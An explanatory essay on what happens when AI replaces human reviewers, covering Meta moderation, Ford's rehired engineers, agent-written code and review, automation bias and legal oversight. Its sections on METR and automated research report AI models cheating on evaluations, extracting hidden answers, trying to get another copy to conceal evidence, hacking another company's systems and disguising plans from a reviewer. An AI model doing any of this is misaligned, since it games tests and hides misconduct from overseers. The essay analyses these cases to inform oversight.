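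The employees and the company could both be right, because an average can improve while some users fare worse. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, and four-fifths of decisions concern posts in English. If AI cuts the error rate to 7% in English but raises it to 15.5% in other languages, the overall rate falls 13%, to 8.7%. An employee who handles complaints in Amharic would see the error rate rise by more than half, even though Meta's test would show an improvement.

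The figure also covers only the enforcement decision, so it leaves out what happens to a mistake afterwards. Take a million decisions and suppose, again with invented numbers, that layoffs make errors harder to correct:

| | Human reviewers | AI with fewer staff behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 100,000 | 87,000 |
| Share later put right | 60% | 40% |
| Mistakes that remain | 40,000 | 52,200 |

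The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, but about 30% more mistakes go uncorrected. In this example, Meta's users end up worse off if the share of mistakes that get corrected falls below about 54%.

Limited evidence suggests problems with appeals. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. Of 296 cases in which someone reported an appeal, it could document a response in only 98, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of them. The organisation can record only the cases it learns about, and the rise may partly reflect its growing reputation. The records also do not show that each removal was wrong or that AI caused it. In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions, recommended more effective appeals,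 with human review in difficult cases.

The results of Meta's test also depend on how the company defined a correct decision. It is unknown whether Meta scored decisions against its written policy. If it did, a moderator who kept a post up because removing it under the policy would be absurd would be marked wrong, and a model that removed the post would be marked right. The test might then record a loss of useful judgement as an increase in accuracy.

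Human moderation had problems too. Harrison Dupré writes that Meta outsourced much of the work to poorly paid staff in Kenya, whose treatment led critics to call their employer a sweatshop. People who have to review a stream of disturbing videos for very little money may not have the time or freedom to use much judgement. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may reproduce some of what those reviewers knew. But as reviewers leave, the models will have fewer new decisions to learn from, even as slang and satire keep changing.

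One employee gave a clearer example of informal help disappearing, saying that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anyone able to help with a nuanced case. No rule had required staff to take up a friend's complaint or ring a colleague in another team. These favours corrected some mistakes, but most Facebook users never had access to them, just as most investors never had floor brokers' privileges. Their loss matters to users without such contacts only if well-connected complainants used to alert Meta to faults that affected other people too.

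Cost-cutting could have caused much of this without any AI. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, a Reuters investigation (Paul, 2026), describes a restructuring called Project OT, in which executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 and cancelled planning for a second round in November. It declined to say which units the plan covered. If a company kept every moderator but disbanded the teams that handled difficult complaints, users would still have nobody to talk to.

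On balance, the staff accounts are good evidence that Meta lost working relationships and ways of correcting errors, but weaker evidence that its AI makes worse first decisions than the people it replaced. Meta's 13% claim concerns only those first decisions. Meta has continued to move work from people to AI, so there is no repair to judge yet.

### Ford's engineers

Ford brought people back, and its results improved. In June 2026 it acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on AI to control vehicle quality. Charles Poon, its vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected that giving its design requirements to an AI system would produce a high-quality product. Many experienced engineers had left before anyone recorded what they knew, and the automated tools reinforced flawed assumptions instead of exposing defects.

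Over three years Ford put 350 experienced engineers on the problem. IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%* (2026) describes a mixture of returning staff, specialists from suppliers, new recruits and people promoted from within, although the headline of Stan (2026), *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, suggests that all of them were former employees. The engineers train younger colleagues, rebuild the data that feeds Ford's machine-learning tools and reprogram the tools that performed badly. They also run compulsory troubleshooting meetings and look for faults early in development.

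The research firm J.D. Power counts the problems per 100 vehicles in its annual study of new cars. Ford's score fell from 193 in 2025 to 152 in 2026, which put it first among mainstream brands for the first time in 16 years. The industry average also fell, from 192 to 175, but that general trend doesn't explain 24 points of Ford's 41-point drop. Ford had started near the industry average, so this was not just a recovery from an unusually bad year.

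Still, the 350 engineers can't be credited with all of the improvement. Ford also set up a 40-person software quality team and introduced more than 100,000 automated tests. It involved suppliers earlier in development, which Ford says cut launch problems by about 30% in the first year. Conway (2026), in *Ford is Celebrating Huge Quality Strides*, adds that the company dealt firmly with suppliers of poor parts. No carmaker made these other changes without the engineers, so the engineers' separate contribution is unknown. They may well have improved the tests by knowing what to test for.

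Ford's recall figures are less favourable. The company issued a record 153 recall campaigns in 2025 and had issued 51 by late June 2026, a pace of a little over 100 for the year. Executives argue that recalls mostly concern older vehicles and should decline as newer ones replace them. That is reasonable, but it means the recall figures cannot yet confirm the improvement.

Ford had been cutting jobs for years, and not only because of AI. IBTimes UK counts about 5,300 salaried roles lost since 2020, while Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) puts the cuts at 7,000. Engineers who leave take their knowledge with them, whether Ford replaces them with software, graduates or nobody. The company's mistake may have been to assume that AI could make up for that loss.

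This looks like lost expertise. An experienced engineer can tell that a bracket will crack after two winters even though it meets its specification, and Ford wanted her to say so. There is no sign in these accounts that anyone at Ford was gaming a quality score, or that its engineers had restrained managers who wanted to sell bad cars. Lost expertise is easier to restore than a lost constraint, because the operator wants it back. Ford could hire people who had it and give them authority over the design process, and some of what they know can be used to improve data and tests.

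Ford also paid for its own mistakes. Faulty cars led to warranty claims and recalls, and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, valued the recent fall in these costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Australian government, by contrast, collected money from false debts for four years before they cost it $1.2 billion, and when Instagram removes a shopkeeper's account by mistake, the shopkeeper bears most of the loss. An operator that bears little of the cost of its mistakes, or bears it only years later, can go a long time without wanting its reviewers back.

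## What happens when AI agents do most of the work in software and AI research?

A software company usually suffers from its own bad code sooner than a welfare agency suffers from issuing false debts, so it has more reason to keep people checking the work. AI developers are a useful case because they both sell AI agents and use them to build the next ones.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share is measured in lines of code, so it reveals little about who decided what the code should do. Anthropic considers it conservative because the count misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines not credited to Claude include some that other software generated.

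Anthropic also estimates that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

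Both figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says Anthropic built its research index from Slack messages and other internal records. The public cannot see these records. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, had warned that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

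METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw unreleased results. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, but was very unsure of that share. It found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic could redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers cannot check much of this.

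### What is left for people to look at

Anthropic's staff now spend more of their time supervising. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents' working hours at the company passed people's in March 2026. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, which shows that people are still needed. But the figure doesn't measure how carefully people review the work, and some engineers may approve it without reading it closely.

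In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Raj reports that monitoring software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocks about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people receive about 50. Engineers also review what their own agents produce, but staff who look for odd behaviour across the whole company will personally see very little of it.

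Software has taken over some code review too. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before Anthropic merges it. When the company tested it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that good engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. This is evidence in favour of automated review, but the test included only bugs that people had missed, so it cannot show how often the software would miss bugs that people catch.

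Some of what people contributed happened outside reviews. One employee quoted by Anthropic recalls a "gift economy of small favors", such as helping a colleague to get a script running. Claude does this faster and leaves nobody owing a favor, but the employee calls each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who helps with a script also sees what it is for, and may ask an awkward question about it. The evidence here is one person's remark, and nobody has measured how many such questions now go unasked at Anthropic.

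### A company that doubled its output

Better evidence on code review comes from a company that does not sell AI models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

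The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise was company-wide and may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times.

Developers can easily game a target based on the number of pull requests by splitting one change into three. He and his colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and very small ones became less common. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, but it rose as each developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make splitting unlikely, though AI tools may write more lines than a person would for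 the same change. None of the checks measures whether customers wanted the extra features.

Review changed much more than the merged count would suggest:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
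| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were now 310. On these figures, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were not doing less work.

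Before AI wrote most of the code, half of all pull requests were already being merged after an approval without comment. Some of those approvals were probably rubber-stamping, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Reviewers did engage with AI-written code when they looked at it. After the mandate, and adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

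### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six points. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

A merge rate is weak evidence of code quality once the reviewers have changed, because a company that approves more code without reading it will merge more code, good or bad. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If the company had been merging code that soon broke the product, somebody would probably have undone it, and the share of merged changes that were reverted would have risen.

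But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose that a company merges 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty, and that its engineers find and revert half of those. The revert rate is 1%. Later it merges 2,000 changes, of which 60 are faulty, and engineers who no longer know the code so well find and revert a third. The revert rate is still 1%, yet the number of faults left in the product has risen from 10 to 40. (These numbers are invented.)

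A flat revert rate also fits the opposite explanation, that human review never caught many serious faults and AI reviewers catch at least as many. The data cannot distinguish between the two. He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and that growth in the total number of pull requests dilutes the share reverted. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

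This firm may not be typical, because it gave its developers unlimited AI tools and much of its code was new. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. The rate was lowest for "fleet operators", people who run many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout. But colleagues had reviewed only about 50% of these same people's pull requests in early 2024, before agents arrived, so automation explains at most part of their low rate.

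*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost no pull requests without review, whether a person or an agent had written them. Projects that did skip review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without it, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. The study suggests that projects reserve people's attention for riskier changes.

Tests may be a poor place for human reviewers to save attention, because a test is the stated objective for the code it checks. If an agent writes both and nobody reads the test, the agent can meet the objective by writing a test that is easy to pass.

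### Cheating and the score

METR had this sort of problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR gives each model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results it calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time.

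METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment, or of methods that a task forbids, to get a better result. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
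|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

An evaluator who only counted passed tests would have reported a time horizon about 24 times as long as the one METR's usual method gives. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

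The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having found the cheating, because any it missed still counts as success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not apply to other work. Still, the same model cheated in most of the programming tasks described earlier.

METR took some comfort from how visible the misconduct was, because if OpenAI's monitoring can find cheating, it can probably find worse things. But a future model that seemed to misbehave much less might worry METR more, because developers could have trained it to hide its misconduct. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a company judges its models by the number of incidents it detects, a model could therefore score better by hiding its misconduct.

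OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Misconduct by agents also extends beyond test scores. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

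### Authors who rejected the agents' papers

Tests can settle whether a program runs, but somebody has to judge whether a research question was worth asking and whether the answer is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and access to the web. The researchers who had written the original papers, and so were best placed to judge, then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

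Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and started from ideas close to the authors' own. But they rejected those ideas after trying them on small or artificial data sets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half of their model budget, and the papers broke the conference's length limits.

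Kirgis and colleagues also told the agents to send drafts to other AI systems for criticism. Across dozens of rounds, those systems never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the researchers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text and continuing the same experiments. The AI reviewers had no power to stop the work or make the agents start again, whereas the researchers could refuse the result. That power is a large part of what makes the researchers' review a constraint rather than just advice.

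Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers they were grading, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers poor enough that this hardly matters, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. They had not yet tested the newer Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, which may do better.

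Ordinary peer review would be a weaker barrier. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only those that are accepted. If each bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Human judgement can be gamed as well, particularly when reviewers have little time and cannot see the developer's other submissions.

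### Research that a benchmark can judge

The same model did much better in a study that measured success numerically. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed and tried ways to train the model, and built on one another's results.

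People chose the measures before the agents began. For each problem there were three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

If a model's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it has closed 0.6 of the gap. The researchers then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. Results of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one of the tests.

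The researchers added further checks against gaming. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them completely. Petri, an automated auditing tool, tested the trained models in simulated conversations. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran.

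The agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Petri also showed improvement in almost every case. The researchers paid 28 people with experience of AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

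Some agents cheated anyway. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Agents also copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer, and a few cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The model that confirmed the cheating was again Claude Opus 4.8, so the count may leave out tricks that it did not recognise as cheating. The researchers also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

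The type of task may explain part of the gap between these results and the rejected papers. Chen and colleagues picked problems that people had already defined and learned to measure, and an agent could test an idea in about half an hour. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. The studies differ in other ways too. But on this evidence, a good set of measures can replace much of a reviewer's judgement about which method to keep, provided that people first use their own judgement to choose the measures and hide some of them from the agents.

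Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which would benefit if Claude could do this work. They are careful about its scope, however, and cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers what happens if agents produce work with systematic errors even without sabotaging anything. Where people and agents both find a task hard to judge, neither may notice the errors, and a developer could become confident that a dangerous model is safe. The argument is theoretical, but the rejected papers mildly support it. In those papers, agents presented weak results as findings, and experts who had spent months on the same questions were available to object.

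Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, which covered the same ten problems. The version that Anthropic released after its full training scored 72%. If the early version had another problem that nobody had thought to measure, Claude Sonnet 5 had no score to improve for it, and someone would have had to notice it some other way.

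## Why does putting a reviewer back often restore so little?

Reviewers who must approve every decision may not have time to check each one properly. Suppose an insurer has automated its claims desk, grown uneasy about the results, and hired two reviewers. It requires approval from one of them before each decision letter goes out. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this and the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, they have about 86 seconds per claim. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the file, study the photographs and sometimes ring the claimant, the two can check only 1,200 claims a month, or 12%. Checking every claim properly would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 17 reviewers.

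Suppose also that 500 of the software's decisions are wrong. Reviewers who pick 1,200 claims at random and check them properly will open about 60 of the wrong ones. If they recognise 80% of those, they correct 48. Reviewers who give every claim 86 seconds might recognise only 5% of the wrong decisions, and correct 25. The second method corrects about half as many mistakes, but it looks better to anyone who counts approvals, because it puts a person's approval on all 10,000 files. (The error and detection rates are invented.)

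The insurer could send its reviewers only the 1,000 difficult claims, which would take 200 hours and fit within their month. But the claims have to be sorted first, and if the software does this, any difficult claim it misclassifies as simple never reaches a person. Reviewers also tend to fall further behind as automation speeds up the work they review. At the software firm that He and co-authors studied, for instance, the share of changes reviewed by a person fell as output grew.

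### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A review can still count as one when the reviewer barely looks at the case, as happened at the American health insurer Cigna. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described the practice in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A Cigna system called PxDx flagged treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis on the company's list. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

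Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common and relatively inexpensive procedures, that the technology is simple sorting and not AI, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is refused may still have to pay the bill. Cigna could also argue that a doctor has little to add when the only question is whether two codes match, but then the doctor's signature adds little as well. Many American states require a doctor to exercise medical judgement before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, and having a doctor sign a batch of unopened files lets the insurer appear to meet that requirement without any such judgement.

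### Agreeing with the machine

More time would not necessarily fix this, because reviewers who see a machine's answer first are inclined to accept it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that clearly showed this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

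| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The researchers invented the AI product and its suggestions, so the percentages may not apply in a hospital, where radiologists learn a tool's weaknesses over months.

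Training doesn't reliably stop reviewers from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw its normal recommendations. The other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

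However, people do not always defer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. The public showed automation bias, meaning they followed wrong advice from an AI system, at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

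Reviewers sometimes defer to a machine more because disagreeing takes effort than because they trust it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked an AI system's annotations of emissions tables. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked an annotation as wrong made significantly fewer corrections and left more errors in place. Similarly, the insurer's reviewer can approve a rejection with one click, but overturning it may mean reopening the file, writing a new letter and explaining herself to her manager.

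For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used automated systems in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director told them that his team usually follows the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If the insurer asks reviewers to justify every override but no approvals, they will approve more of the software's recommendations, regardless of how good the software is.

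### Looking for rare faults

Good software also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner because they had learned to expect nothing.

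Researchers later disputed the explanation. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer and found that the effect disappeared, which suggested that people had seen the rare items but pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the effect survived in more complicated searches even when people could correct themselves. On either account, reviewers are likely to miss rare problems if an approval screen accepts their decision on the first click.

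Reviewing a claim is harder than finding a hammer in a suitcase, so these numbers are only illustrative. If 1% of the insurer's 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those, they correct 70. If they also mistakenly overturn 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 99 errors, and the insurer would have made fewer errors without them. As software improves, reviewers find fewer errors, pay less attention and have more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

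Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate matter as well as the true rate. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of which 30% contained errors. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked at the source material at least once in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, they never looked at it in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. The reviewers worked from a written prompt and were apparently AI models, so this is evidence about how a sensible checker rations effort, not about human attention. But people also ration effort. A reviewer who has approved 400 sound decisions in a row may reasonably conclude that the next one is sound, and gaming can then begin while nobody is looking. Seeded cases can counter this by making faults less rare.

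### Losing the skill

Reviewers can also lose the ability to do the work they are checking. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the best evidence. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors then performed some examinations with the system and others without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

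The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, so their unaided detection rate had fallen by about a fifth. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the centres did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. If doctors used AI on the patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the rest. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so tiredness or haste may have contributed to the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the AI's highlight, a habit they could presumably unlearn.

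In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents pose the same risk more widely, because extended use erodes the skills needed to oversee them. This is a position paper that draws on research about other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers and regulators tell users to double-check the output but give them almost no means of doing so.

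The insurer's first two reviewers may have spent ten years handling claims and know what a neglected roof looks like. When they retire, their replacements will only have watched software decide. One hospital doctor told Lee and colleagues that the AI tools were too opaque to learn from during her training, so she began using them after she had developed her own judgement by other means. New reviewers can't do the same at an insurer where people no longer handle claims.

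### Blame without authority

An insurer can benefit from a reviewer who catches nothing, because it still has someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

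One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' errors. Those errors were serious, but the pilots had to take over when the automation could no longer fly the plane, and its routine use had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

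Lee and colleagues found a less obvious form of this problem in banks, where automated systems approved or refused loans and staff passed on the result. One banker said of refused customers that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical or natural disaster. The managers thought this context mattered, and it is the kind of soft information that makes human judgement valuable, but the system gave them little opportunity to record it or change the outcome.

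Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes over which a system has taken some or all of the authority. The study had only 16 volunteers from three fields, so it can describe the arrangement but cannot show how common it is. It also did not measure whether such workers check less carefully, though they might, since someone who cannot change a decision gains little by examining it.

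Organisations can use AI without creating crumple zones. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that when responsibility is lost in an automated system, somebody designed the system or the institution in a way that allowed it. They would require clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that the system works. On the claims desk, the second requirement would rule out a screen that shows a reviewer the software's decision and reason code but not the photographs.

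### Amazon's case against constant approval

In June 2026 several outlets reported that Amazon had turned against human approval of AI agents. These reports, including The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, were based on one interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and engineer at Amazon Security, gave to the technology site The Register. He said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job, then an "okay" job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

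Brandwine had presented the underlying idea at an Amazon conference in 2017, before today's AI agents existed. He drew on "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It describes how skipping a step becomes normal when people do it and nothing bad happens. His example was a hospital worker who runs to every alarm on the first day but stops responding after weeks of false alarms.

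None of the reports gives figures for how often Amazon's staff approved bad actions, or how quickly their reviewing got worse, so the statement is an experienced engineer's opinion, but it fits older evidence. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982 that often stopped with an obscure error message and a prompt to press P to proceed. Operators did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case the operator restarted the machine several times while it delivered repeated overdoses. Faulty software caused the overdoses, and the confirmation step that should have caught them failed because operators had come to press P by reflex.

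Amazon also has a commercial reason to hold this view. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step. The Next Web reports similar views at Google, Microsoft and IBM, but they all sell AI too, so their agreement adds little support. IBM's phrase for putting a person in the loop, "liability laundering", still describes a moral crumple zone well.

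Brandwine's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* explains that Amazon objects to approval at high speed, when an agent may act dozens of times a minute, and is not abolishing human oversight. An engineer who reads one finished change can work out what it is for, but someone who approves every command sees fragments and has a few seconds for each. Brandwine's argument is a good reason to stop asking people for constant approvals, and it also applies to a reviewer with 86 seconds per claim, but it gives little reason to end human review altogether.

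### What the law requires

Lawmakers nevertheless rely heavily on human reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime it covers depends on, and raises the question of what must be true of the person for that safeguard to be real. European and British law now partly answer that question.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

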